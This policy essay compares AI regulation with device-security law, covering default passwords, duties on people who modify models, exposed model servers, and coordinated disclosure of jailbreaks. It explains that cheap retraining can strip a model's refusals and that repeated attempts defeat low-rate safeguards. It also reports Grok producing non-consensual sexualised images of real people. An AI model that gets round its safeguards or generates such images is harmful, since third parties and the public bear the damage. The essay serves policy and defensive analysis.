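The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides duties among model providers, providers of the systems built on models, and "deployers", who use those systems. Its rule for high-risk systems is much like the one for devices, in that a company that puts its name on a system or substantially modifies it becomes its provider. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that despite this division of duties, no one may end up being held responsible, because each party has only part of the relevant information.

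The Commission uses a different measure for general-purpose models. Under its July 2025 guidance, someone who modifies a model counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than about one third of the computing power used to train the original, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026).

An example shows how high that bar is. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations in training at

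C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. C is then about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, and one third of that is 3 × 10²⁴. A modifier who retrains the whole model would need about 5 trillion tokens of new text to reach it.

Suppose somebody retrains the model on 10,000 sample answers of 1,000 tokens each to stop it from refusing harmful requests. That is 10 million tokens, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, which is 500,000 times below the threshold. The sample size is an assumption, but the retraining would still fall below the threshold if the sample were a thousand times larger. Williams and colleagues cite research in which retraining typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, and other studies in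 which people cheaply removed a model's refusals while largely preserving its abilities. A modification that used the full 1% would still be about 33 times below the threshold.

The criterion has a sensible purpose, since somebody who adds a third of the original training has in effect built a new model and can reasonably be expected to document and test it. It also spares thousands of small firms from a provider's duties. But it considers only how much training was added, while the device rule on substantial modification considers how a change affects the product. A reseller who gives every router the same password therefore becomes a manufacturer, but someone who removes a powerful model's refusals and publishes it does not become a provider.

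Application makers can fall outside the criterion. A "harness", the software that gives a model tools, instructions and memory, can greatly change what the model can do without retraining. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls such a system and can foresee its behaviour should have to assess what it can do. They limit this duty to those who report or rely on test results, because attackers would ignore it.

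### Duties on the modifier

Williams and colleagues set out three options, which a lawmaker could combine. The first is to regulate modifiers directly, for example by making them register, test the altered model and report incidents. The second is to make the original developer guard against risky alterations. The third is to add no new regulations and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer rules about when victims can sue.

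Regulating modifiers directly gives an authority someone to act against when an altered model is dangerous. But modifiers range from students to multinationals, and many know little about the model they are altering. Some do not realise they have weakened its safeguards, because retraining on harmless material can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A clinic that trains a model on its own patient letters might do this by accident and not know how to test for it.

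The paper therefore proposes a narrow test that would apply only to altered versions of models that the law already regulates. A modifier would have duties if they knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had another reason, such as a warning from the developer, to think that the change created an unacceptable risk. They would then have to register and show either that the risk had not risen unacceptably or that they had dealt with it.

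This comes much closer to the device rule, because a cheap change can trigger it. The person who published the model without refusals would have duties, but the clinic would have them only if somebody had warned it. A criminal who alters a model at home will not register, but often depends on versions that others have made and shared. A duty could reach people who share those versions under a name whose reputation matters to them.

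When the paper appeared, there was little direct evidence of harm to support such a duty. The paper found verifiable cases of damage from modified models "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. It recommends starting with guidance and duties on developers, and extending the law to some modifiers if harm continues.

### Foreseeable alterations and the original developer

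Developers know that people will retrain their models to remove refusals, and they can test for this before release. They are also easier to find than an anonymous modifier and better able to pay damages. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires device makers to secure their products under conditions they can reasonably foresee, including uses they did not intend.

Williams and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could check who wants to retrain it, limit how much they may change, and watch for training material about weapons. The developer could also leave a safety margin when it judges the model's risks, on the assumption that customers will make the model more capable. Several developers said in 2025 that they already did some of this. A rule would bind the other developers, and would also have to stop a developer from setting up a subsidiary to make alterations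 it could not make itself.

Most of these measures are useless for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. If the developer were responsible for everything anyone later did to the model, its only safe option might be not to release it. Researchers and small companies would then lose models they use for good purposes, and the largest developers would gain more control over the market. Close monitoring of hosted models also has a drawback, since it may require storing private conversations for long periods.

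Developers also cannot foresee every alteration. A test before release shows what the developer's own staff could get the model to do, and a later team with better tools may get it to do more. Riegler and colleagues therefore treat such a test as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. They want developers to publish the test conditions, and to test before release if they will have no control over the model afterwards.

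A reasonable compromise is to make the developer responsible for alterations that are easy and well known when it releases the model, such as removing refusals. The developer of an open-weight model would have to test a version with the refusals trained away and decide on that basis whether to publish the model. If that version could help somebody break into a hospital's network, the developer could not defend the release by pointing to refusals it knew would not last. If a modifier later spent months teaching the model a dangerous skill that nobody had expected, the modifier would be responsible for the resulting harm.

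Device law more readily moves responsibility to whoever modifies a product, but there the modifier can be assumed to be a business with goods to sell. When someone known only by a username modifies an AI model, moving the whole duty to that person leaves the victim with nobody to hold responsible.

### Could hosts play the retailer's part?

When the law cannot reach a device's maker, it holds the importer and the shop responsible. The nearest equivalents for AI models are websites such as Hugging Face, where people download models, and cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure, which run models for paying customers.

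Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a site that hosts software on an open repository is a distributor only if it also supplies the software as part of a commercial activity. Requiring model-sharing sites to act like shops would go further than the device rules do.

Model-sharing sites would also find it harder than retailers to check what they distribute. A retailer such as Currys can choose its suppliers and look for a CE mark, but a model-sharing site accepts uploads from strangers, and a general-purpose model carries no equivalent mark. Spending half an hour checking each of 900,000 models would take 450,000 hours, or about a year's work for 250 people. Automated checks could cover more models but would miss some problems, and they might block harmless research.

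A duty that begins with a warning would be easier to meet. It could be based on the UK importer's duty to act on a breach that it knows about, or ought to know about. A site that hosts models would have to investigate a credible report, remove the model if necessary and tell the authorities. It could also ask uploaders which model they started from and whether they had changed its safeguards. It could then look first at the altered models that people download most.

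Removing a model from the large hosting sites would achieve less than removing a camera from sale, because one remaining copy of the model can supply everyone who wants it. But these sites make models easy to find and use, so some people would give up if they had to search elsewhere. Williams and colleagues leave the question of regulating these sites to further research.

A cloud company that runs a model for customers can monitor and stop its use, much as a developer that hosts its own model can, so it has more control than a shop has over a camera it has already sold. It could reasonably be required to check high-risk customers and act on warnings, even if another company trained the model. A cloud company that only rents out bare machines may not know which model a customer is running, and a duty to find out would mean searching through the customer's private work.

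## Banning a dangerous default

Once a lawmaker has decided who must act, the simplest duty to write is a ban on one dangerous setting. For connected devices, that setting was the default password, which is set at the factory. The bans cover only factory passwords that many units share or that a stranger can easily guess.

### How the rules define a bad password

California's law on connected devices, SB 327, broadly requires manufacturers to give each device a "reasonable security feature" that suits what the device does and the information it handles, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. If people can log in from outside the local network, the version in Justia's *2018 California Code* (2018) treats the feature as reasonable when each device either has a unique factory password or makes its user create a new login before the first use.

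California's law names two designs that satisfy it, but it does not strictly ban shared passwords, because a manufacturer that uses neither design can still argue that its device is reasonably secure. Legislators later added another option, recorded in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. A manufacturer can have an outside body assess the device under a labelling scheme that follows criteria from NIST, the US standards agency, and put the label on the product.

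The California text does not define "unique" any further, so a manufacturer could number its passwords "camera00001", "camera00002" and so on, and each would be unique. The broad duty of reasonable security might still prohibit this, but someone would have to argue that it does. A reader pointed out this gap in a comment under Schneier's *The UK Bans Default Passwords* (2024). The comment also noted that if the device makes the user create a new login, nothing in the text requires the old factory password to stop working.

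The UK regulations close both gaps. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) requires a password to be either "unique per product" or chosen by the user. A unique password must not be based on a counter or public information. It can be based on an identifier such as the serial number only if the manufacturer uses an accepted cryptographic method to derive it. It also must not be guessable in any other way that is unacceptable under good industry practice, defined as the practice expected of a skilled and experienced cryptographer.

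The rule applies once a product has left its "factory default state", the state it is in after assembly or a reset. A manufacturer may therefore use one shared password for setup, as long as that password no longer works afterwards. The bans on counters and serial numbers cover only passwords that the manufacturer creates, so an owner may still choose "12345". The regulations also exclude some secrets that work much like passwords, including API keys, such as those customers use to call a hosted model.

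Most of this wording follows EN 303 645, a consumer-device standard from the European standards body ETSI (2020). Its provision 5.1-1 requires passwords to be unique per device or defined by the user. Provision 5.1-2 requires manufacturers to generate unique passwords in a way that reduces the risk of automated attacks on a whole class of device. The standard's examples of what to avoid include "password1" and "password2", and passwords obviously linked to the name of a Wi-Fi network or to the hardware address that a device sends to its neighbours.

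An example shows why a rule needs both parts. Suppose an attacker can reach 100,000 cameras of one model, knows how the manufacturer generates the cameras' passwords, and tries ten guesses a minute on each one.

| How the manufacturer sets the password | Cameras open after one minute | Time until half are open |
|---|---|---|
| The same password on all cameras | 100,000 | Under a minute |
| A counter from 1 to 100,000 | About 10 | 3.5 days |
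| Eight random lower-case letters and digits | Almost certainly none | About 270,000 years |

Numbered passwords delay this kind of attack by only days, while random ones stop it. Limits on repeated guessing would also help. ETSI provision 5.1-5 requires them for any device with enough computing power, but the UK regulations did not adopt it.

Draft text in ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024) later extended both provisions to passwords that machines use to log in to each other. Those logins matter because a botnet can exploit a password whether it was meant for the owner or for another machine.

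The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires products to have a "secure by default configuration" and to keep out unauthorised users by appropriate means, such as a login, but its list of security requirements, in Annex I, does not mention shared passwords. The manufacturer assesses the risks to work out what these requirements mean for its product. Annex I also requires manufacturers to minimise the harm their products do to services on other devices or networks, which is the harm that Dyn suffered.

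A shared password on a camera would almost certainly break the EU rule, and so would many other weaknesses that the UK rule doesn't cover. But under the EU rule, two manufacturers can disagree in good faith about what is secure enough for a light bulb, while a rule on passwords requires the same thing of both.

### Devices with no password at all

Another reader of Schneier's post asked how soon somebody would argue that a device has no default password because, by default, it has no password. The ETSI provision leaves room for that argument because it applies only "where passwords are used". The UK text also regulates passwords without requiring a device to have one.

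The European Commission dealt with this problem in January 2025. EU rules on radio equipment, which cover most wireless devices, have included cybersecurity requirements since 1 August 2025, and a series of technical standards called EN 18031 turns those requirements into detailed specifications. Normally, if a manufacturer follows such a standard, authorities assume its product meets the law unless somebody shows otherwise, which is called a "presumption of conformity". But the clauses on default passwords allowed manufacturers to let users choose not to set or use a password. The European Commission (2025) concluded that such a product would not address the risk of unauthorised access, and it accepted the standards only with a restriction.

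According to the European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024*, a manufacturer that makes every user set a password can assess its own product. One that lets users skip the password loses the presumption of conformity and must use an independent testing body, of which 24 were qualified when the guidance came out. The testing body could still approve the product if something else protects it. But the insecure choice becomes slower and more expensive, and for a cheap device that may have much the same effect as a ban.

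A device without a password may or may not let a stranger in, and a good rule has to distinguish between the two cases. On the TP-Link camera that Van Harten and colleagues tested, the local account is switched off until the owner creates a login, so a stranger has nothing to log in to. A camera that shows its pictures to anyone who connects also has no password, and it is less secure than one with the password "admin".

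### How common default passwords are now

The best available figure on default passwords is old and comes from manuals. Van Harten and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Blythe, Sombatruang and Johnson, who looked at 270 consumer devices and found documentation for 170. According to that documentation, 4.7% of the 170, or eight devices, shipped with a default password. Smart TVs did so most often.

The documentation listed a default password for eight of 170 devices, but nothing is known about the 100 devices without documentation. If none of those 100 had a default password, the share among all 270 would be 3%, and if all of them did, it would be 40%. The manuals may also be incomplete, because a manufacturer that leaves a hidden service login in its software is unlikely to print it in the manual. And a default password in a manual is not necessarily one that other units share.

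Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is limited. Van Harten and colleagues found no shared password on any of the six best-selling devices they chose in January 2025. Even if a third of all devices on sale had one, a random sample of six would include no such device about one time in eleven.

The study appeared before California's law took effect and five years before the UK's, so the bans shouldn't be credited with the 4.7%. Manufacturers may have acted early because they saw the laws coming, but they also had commercial reasons to change. Many devices now work through a phone app and an account with the manufacturer, which lets owners use them away from home and often leaves no separate password on the device. Nobody appears to have repeated the count with the same method since the bans took effect.

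Comparing countries would not settle whether the ban worked either, for the same reason as with disclosure policies. Schneier predicted that manufacturers would remove default passwords everywhere instead of building a separate device for California or the UK, so countries with and without the ban could look alike even if it worked very well.

Older devices also stay in use. On the day the UK ban took effect, Carla V's *Smart devices*, a notice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, still told consumers to change any default password they found.

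### Why the ban was workable

A flat ban applies the same rule to every product, so regulators do not have to weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it prevents in each case, as the Hand formula would require. But it does damage if the rule is wrong for many products. Four features of default passwords made a ban right for almost every product.

Mirai relied on a short list of factory logins, so lawmakers could identify the fault. Famera and colleagues still describe changing the default login as one of the easiest and probably most practical defences. Default logins were never the only cause, as the router flaw showed, and some later botnets have spread without using passwords. A ban can still be worthwhile as long as the cause it removes accounts for a good share of the harm.

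To fix a dangerous default password, the manufacturer only has to change what it does at the factory. *RTFM* (2024), a study of the support that platform companies give to device developers, recommends a password that is hard to guess but possible to remember, such as three random words, and that the device restores after a factory reset. None of this requires new research, and it is well worth the 50 cents a camera assumed earlier.

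The ban on shared default passwords blocks no legitimate use of a camera, because a camera with its own password does everything that a camera with a shared one does. Manufacturers can also avoid passwords altogether. ETSI gives the example of a device that creates a digital certificate during setup and recognises its owner through a phone app.

Anyone can check for shared default passwords before a device goes on sale, without the manufacturer's cooperation and without waiting for an attack. A shopkeeper can open two boxes of the same model and compare the passwords on the labels. If they match, the product fails.

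Anyone can rule out a single shared password by finding two different labels, but different labels do not prove that the passwords are random or reveal a login buried in the software. One of Schneier's commenters objected that the government would never take apart every product and examine each update. Labelling schemes partly address this by asking for paperwork. A checklist for one such scheme, on Cyber Policy Portal, requires the developer to supply evidence of how it ensures that passwords are unique. Catching the subtler breaches still takes an expert or an honest manufacturer.

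It also helped that owners who never think about a setting keep the one they are given, so a safer default protects outsiders without anyone having to persuade the owner. But a person who wants to cause harm will change the setting if the product allows it.

### Model servers and agents without a login

Programs that run AI models on a person's own computer are the closest AI equivalent of the insecure camera. Ollama, a popular free program of this kind, has no login of its own. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An owner can change one setting to use it from another machine, but if the computer is reachable from the internet, strangers can then use the model too.

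In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that were running Ollama and open to the internet. Nearly half were set up to let the model call other programs. The total is of the same order of magnitude as the number of devices in the Mirai botnet in September 2016, but it counts every such computer seen in almost ten months of scanning, so fewer were online at any one time.

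A stranger who finds such a server can use it to write fraudulent messages at the owner's expense. No provider monitors the requests or can cut off the stranger's access. If the model can call other programs, the stranger may also be able to get further into the owner's network or use the machine to attack someone else. Like the camera owners, most people running these servers probably don't know that they are helping anyone.

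A dangerous default can do more harm in an AI agent that runs on a person's own computer, because the agent may read the owner's email and files and carry out commands. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became popular at the start of 2026, and by the end of January Censys could see more than 21,000 copies from the internet. Many of those copies were visible but not open, because they asked for an access code.

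A ban would suit this problem well. The problem has one known cause, a program that accepts requests from the internet without checking who sent them. The fix is cheaper than it was for cameras, because software can generate a random access code when it is installed, with no label to print. A legitimate user only has to enter the code once on each machine. A tester can check a program before its release by installing it on one computer, opening it to the network and trying to connect from another.

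Copying the device rules word for word would fail. A ban on shared passwords would not cover programs like Ollama, which have no password. The Commission found the same gap in EN 18031. If a developer added a login, it would probably use an API key, which the UK definition of a password excludes. A rule limited to the settings at installation would also miss the problem, because Ollama does not accept connections from other machines at that point. The rule should instead forbid a program from accepting such connections until it can recognise authorised users. An expert could still set up an open server, but would have to do so deliberately.

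The rule would be hard to apply to volunteers who give their software away, for whom the Cyber Resilience Act makes allowances. It would be easiest to apply to companies that sell model servers or agents, or install them on machines they sell. It would not stop a criminal who runs a model at home, because that person already has the access they want.

### Image tools that undress real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI provides there, to alter photographs that other people had posted. They asked it to put women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or see-through clothing, and Grok posted the results in public replies. The people in the photographs were third-party victims. Many had never used Grok, and some found out only when they saw the pictures.

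The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate includes sexualised images that were not made from a real person's photograph without consent, so it overstates the number that were by an unknown amount. X first restricted image generation to paying users. In mid-January 2026 it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By the end of the month, the UK regulator Ofcom and the European Commission had opened investigations into X.

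Some of the conditions for a ban are clearly met. A ban can describe the harmful function narrowly, and almost nobody has a legitimate need to undress a stranger in a photograph. The provider of a hosted model can change which requests it accepts for all users at once. The default also matters more here than it does for organised crime. Many people used Grok this way because it was a click away on a site they already had open, and some of them would not have bothered to look for a specialised tool.

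This fix is less exact than requiring a random password. The provider needs a filter that recognises a real person, nudity or near-nudity, and a lack of consent, but consent isn't visible in a photograph. If the provider blocks all edits that show real people nude or nearly nude, a swimwear company cannot try its designs on a model who has agreed to it. That loss is small compared with the harm, but "revealing clothing" has no precise boundary, and people will disagree about cases such as sportswear or a medical illustration.

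Testing is also harder. A regulator could photograph consenting adults and ask the tool to undress them in the pictures. This could reveal a failure, but even a hundred refusals would not show that the filter works, because the next user might describe the same picture in different words. The regulator also cannot lawfully test the worst case, whether the tool will make such images of children, without special permission.

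These difficulties mostly disappear for a tool built to undress people in images. Its purpose is clear from its advertising and its buttons, so nobody has to measure how often a filter fails. The UK government announced in December 2025 that it would ban such tools, and said in January 2026 that the ban would be part of its Crime and Policing Bill. Critics pointed out that a ban on tools designed for this purpose might not cover Grok, which does many other things. EU legislators took up a similar ban in 2026 as an amendment to the AI Act.

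A lawmaker could treat the two kinds of tool differently, banning the supply of tools designed to undress people and requiring providers of general image models to block that function and keep their filters working. Regulators would judge these providers on how well they do so. This duty is closer to the EU's "secure by default" than to a password ban. Neither rule would affect copies of an open-weight image model that people have already downloaded, although the ban could still apply to someone who turns such a copy into a public undressing service.

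### Requiring safeguards to be on by default

A more ambitious proposal would require every AI model to come with its safeguards switched on. This sounds like the rule for devices, and it might work similarly for users who are careless or merely curious. A company that builds a children's chatbot on another developer's model may never look at the settings, so it is better if the filter against sexual content is already on.

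The proposal works poorly as a flat ban because "safeguards" covers many different things. A tester can discover a shared password by comparing the labels on two devices, but finding a filter switched on reveals little about whether it stops anything. A provider could comply with a filter that blocks almost nothing or with one that blocks half of all questions about medicine, and the law would treat both as equally safe.

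A narrower version would pass the test. If a provider lets customers turn off a particular safeguard, that safeguard would have to be on by default, and turning it off would take a deliberate step. The cost is small, customers with a good reason can still change the setting, and anyone who opens a new account can see whether the provider complies. For the riskiest functions, the provider could check who the customer is before letting them turn the safeguard off, as in the earlier example of security firms that bypass a filter.

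Banning a dangerous default would do little against the dating-app studio or the suspected ShinyHunters criminals. They were customers with a plan, and they would turn off any safeguard that customers are allowed to turn off. A rule could also require the developer of an open-weight model to publish the version that refuses harmful requests as the standard one. Many ordinary users would keep it, but anyone determined to misuse the model could download an altered version.

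### Why "the model must not help criminals" is too vague to work as a ban

A ban on models helping criminals would meet none of the conditions that made the password rule work, even though it would be the simplest rule and almost everyone agrees with its aim.

In *Best Practices for IoT Security*, Bellman and van Oorschot (2020) examined 1,014 pieces of security advice for connected devices and found that 91% described a result without an action that would achieve it. Some results are specific enough to imply the action, and "no default passwords" is one of their examples. Others, such as "strong security", are too vague to show the reader what to do. They add that a recommendation is not actionable if the way to achieve it is still an open research problem.

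Stopping a general-purpose model from helping criminals is such a problem. Criminals use models to write letters, translate, repair software and hold conversations, and each use has a different remedy or none. As in the dating-app case, a criminal's request often looks the same as an honest one, because the difference lies in what the person does with the answer. Either a friend or a swindler might want a letter to a widow translated. A model that refused everything a criminal might find useful would also refuse most legitimate requests.

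No check before release could settle whether a model complies. Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful requests, chosen at random from those that criminals are likely to make, and it refuses them all. By a standard statistical rule, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If criminals make a million such requests a year, up to 3,000 could still succeed. The real risk is higher because criminals rephrase a request until one version works and then share it with others, rather than choosing requests at random.

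Such a rule would put every developer of a capable model in constant breach. A regulator could then choose whom to punish, and developers would learn nothing about what to change. Device makers would have faced the same problem if Parliament had required that a camera never help an attacker.

Regulators can sometimes break the aim into duties that are specific enough to follow. They could require a provider to check who owns an account it has closed for fraud before restoring it, or to cancel an access key once the customer reports it stolen. An inspector can find out whether the provider took these actions. But a list of such duties is always incomplete, and a developer can follow all of them while a new kind of fraud that uses its model spreads.

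## Requiring developers to receive and report flaws

Lawmakers cannot list in advance every weakness that attackers will find, so they also need to make sure that reports of a weakness reach someone who can act on them. The device rules therefore require manufacturers to give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit. Manufacturers must also tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting one.

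### Receiving reports from outsiders

Professional security researchers and hobbyists find many of the weaknesses in connected devices from outside the companies that make them. In the past, companies sometimes threatened these researchers with legal action. A researcher who cannot find anyone at the company to tell may give up, leaving the weakness in place.

Under the UK's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)*, a manufacturer must publish at least one point of contact for reports about the security of its products. It must also state when people who report a problem will receive an acknowledgement, and when they will receive updates until the problem is resolved. This information must be clear, free, in English, and available without a request or personal details.

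The regulations set no maximum for these response times, so a manufacturer that promised to acknowledge reports within six months would still meet the publication requirement. The rule also does not require manufacturers to fix the flaws reported to them.

Under the industry custom of coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the manufacturer about a weakness privately and the two agree when to make it public. Panesar and colleagues report that manufacturers usually acknowledge a report within 24 to 48 hours and often take 30 to 90 days to resolve the problem. If a manufacturer does nothing, the researcher can keep quiet and leave the devices exposed, ask a public body for help, or publish without the manufacturer's agreement. The threat of publication gives the manufacturer a reason to act that the UK rule does not.

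### Telling the authorities about an attack

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (available on EUR-Lex) has required manufacturers to notify authorities once they become aware that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. The legal definition, which Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* reproduces, requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. A weakness that only a researcher has found does not meet this definition, although anyone may report it voluntarily.

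Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as when an attacker breaks into the manufacturer's update server and could use it to send malicious code to every customer.

One flaw can trigger both duties at different times. Suppose a manufacturer sells a camera in the UK and the EU and has promised to acknowledge reports within two days. A researcher then discovers that a stranger can run commands on the camera over the internet. The dates below are invented.

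| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The researcher reports the flaw | A public contact point and stated response times, under the UK rule |
| 3 March | The manufacturer acknowledges the report | No notice to EU authorities, because no attacker has used the flaw |
| 20 March, 9 a.m. | The manufacturer confirms that a botnet is using the flaw | The EU deadlines start to run |
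| 21 March, 9 a.m. | The manufacturer is still investigating | An early warning within 24 hours, naming the EU countries where it knows the camera is on sale |
| 23 March, 9 a.m. | The manufacturer understands how the attack works | A fuller notice within 72 hours of 20 March, with any measures that it or users can take |
| 2 April | A software fix is ready | A 14-day period starts |
| 16 April | Customers are installing the fix | A final report on the flaw's severity, the fix and anything known about the attacker |

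For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that the manufacturer files each report once, on a single online platform. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security response team, which then passes it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is on sale.

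The duty to receive reports supports the duty to notify, because a manufacturer that nobody can reach may learn of an attack late. The deadlines depend on what the manufacturer knows. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a customer's complaint or a news article can start them, and they apply even to products the manufacturer no longer supports. But a manufacturer does not have to search its old products for attacks. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu adds that a manufacturer counts as aware once an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain. The platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so a regulator who suspects a late report has to rely on the manufacturer's own records.

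Article 14 also requires the manufacturer to warn affected users and tell them how to protect themselves, but it does not require the manufacturer to warn third parties. If the botnet in the example attacked a company like Dyn, the camera's manufacturer would have to warn the cameras' owners but not the company. A national response team may, but need not, inform the public when that would help contain an incident or otherwise serve the public interest.

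Wider warnings can also help attackers. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) points out that the reports amount to a register of dangerous weaknesses, many still without a fix, which is itself an attractive target. The Act therefore lets a national team delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances. It also provides that reporting a flaw does not in itself increase a manufacturer's liability.

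Nobody can yet say whether Article 14 reduces attacks, because it has applied for less than three months. ENISA's first report on trends in the notices is due by September 2028.

### How many manufacturers accept reports

There is much more evidence on the duty to receive reports, because anyone can check a company's website for a policy. Since 2018, Panesar and colleagues' annual survey has checked the websites of manufacturers of popular devices sold around the world.

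| Year | Manufacturers with a disclosure policy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.11% |
| 2023 | 23.99% |
| 2024 | 35.59% |
| 2025 | 40.53% |

The biggest rise, almost 12 percentage points, came in 2024, the year the UK law took effect. The survey also applies a test based on the UK rule. Manufacturers pass if they have a policy and give some information about response times. The share that passed more than doubled from 2023 to 2024 and reached 27.7% in 2025. Manufacturers had less reason to publish response times before a law required it, so this increase is better evidence of the law's influence than the total number of policies.

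The longer trend makes the law's effect look smaller. In 2022, before the law took effect, the researchers extended the trend and forecast a share just under 40% for 2025, almost exactly what they later found. The share rose by an average of 4.4 points a year from 2018 to 2022, and by 4.5 from 2022 to 2025. But the researchers greatly enlarged the sample in 2023, which probably explains that year's fall in the share, and the companies they added may have been less careful about security than those already in it. The law may therefore have done more than the averages suggest, particularly if some manufacturers acted early, as they may have done with passwords.

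Manufacturers new to the sample continue to lower the overall share with a policy. Of the 68 added in 2025, only 16 (23.5%) had one. Without them, the share would have been 43% (183 of 423). Among companies already in the sample, 24 gained a policy that year and five lost one. One of the five was Tefal, whose product manuals still listed the policy's web address after the page had stopped working.

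Comparing regions does not isolate the effect of the UK law either. From 2024 to 2025, the share of manufacturers with a policy rose by about seven percentage points in Europe and eight in North America, but by less than one in Asia. As with the retailer samples, a law in one country can affect companies elsewhere, and the EU's rules were also approaching. Manufacturers without a policy are not necessarily breaking UK law, because some may not sell there.

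The UK law probably encouraged more manufacturers to publish policies and response times. But a policy helps a third-party victim only if somebody reads the reports and fixes the devices. The survey does not count reports received or flaws fixed. Six of the 199 policies told researchers not to publish what they found, which removes much of the pressure on the company to act.

Makers of connected equipment for businesses did much better, and 44 of the 48 that the survey tracks had policies. Businesses can lose money if the equipment they buy is insecure, and may ask about security before buying. That may explain part of the gap, and it fits Schneier's argument that household buyers give manufacturers little reason to spend on security.

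### How a flaw in an AI model differs

Some weaknesses in AI services are ordinary software bugs. If an error on a provider's website reveals customers' access keys, a researcher can report it as they would a weakness in a camera. The harder cases concern the model's own behaviour. In a jailbreak, for example, a user words a request so that the model does something it was trained to refuse.

A software bug usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps. A model often chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Suppose a jailbreak works 2% of the time, and an employee of the developer tries it 20 times to check a researcher's report. The chance that all 20 attempts fail is

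0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If a jailbreak works 2% of the time, an employee who tries it 20 times would see nothing wrong about two times out of three and might close the report. The employee would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work even once. A criminal who sends the request 1,000 times can expect about 20 harmful answers. A useful report therefore has to state how many times the researcher tried the jailbreak, how often it worked, and which model version and settings the researcher used.

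The same jailbreak may also work on models from several developers. If the researcher tells one developer, which strengthens its model and then publishes the jailbreak, users of the other models can copy it. Device makers face a similar problem, because many companies built the Boa web server into their products. But they can list a device's components and look up who else uses them, while no similar list shows which models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

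Security teams commonly score software flaws from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attacker needs physical access. AI developers have no agreed scale like this for harmful behaviour. The same jailbreak might produce insults or help with breaking into a hospital, depending on the request. How much that help matters depends on what the model can do and whether a criminal could get the same help from a free model.

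It is also unclear when a developer has fixed such a flaw. There is no single faulty line of code to correct, and more training may make the jailbreak work less often without removing it. If the success rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, a criminal who sends 1,000 requests still gets about one harmful answer. Whether that reduction is enough depends on the harm.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, adapt the practice of disclosing flaws in devices and software to AI models. They want to address the problem that a developer can dismiss almost any report by saying the model was never meant for that use. They propose that the developer publish an extended description of what the model is for and how it should behave, and outsiders could report any departure from it. An independent panel would settle disputes about whether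 something is a flaw. The programme's scope could grow as people found new uses for the model and new problems with it.

To get flaw reports to everyone who needs them, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of problems, and shared infrastructure to distribute reports among the affected companies. A researcher who found a jailbreak that works on several models would then not have to find and persuade each developer separately.

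*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats cybersecurity as a model for developers' legal responsibility, citing continuous monitoring, coordinated disclosure and a duty to fix known weaknesses. All these proposals rest mainly on analogy, and none includes evidence that a disclosure programme has reduced harm from AI models.

The contact-point requirement would be easy to apply to AI developers. It costs little, an inspector can check compliance in minutes, and nobody has to agree on what counts as a flaw. Lawmakers could improve on the UK rule by also setting a deadline for acknowledging reports. Deadlines for fixing a reported jailbreak would be much harder to write, for the reasons above.

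Developers already accept some reports from outsiders, but their programmes have tended to separate security bugs from harmful behaviour. OpenAI's bug bounty, a scheme that pays for reports, opened in 2023 for security weaknesses and initially excluded jailbreaks. In 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for jailbreaks that would work on many kinds of dangerous request, and offered up to $15,000 for one. Bug bounties are rarer among device makers, 9% of whom ran one in 2025. Companies also steer researchers towards the problems they choose to pay for, so a victim of romance fraud may find that no programme covers what happened.

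### Protecting the people who look for flaws

A researcher who wants to test a camera can buy one and attack it at home. To test a hosted model, a researcher has to send harmful requests to the developer's servers, which usually breaches the terms of use. The developer may be unable to tell an honest tester's requests from a criminal's, and it may close the account, which ends the research, or threaten to sue.

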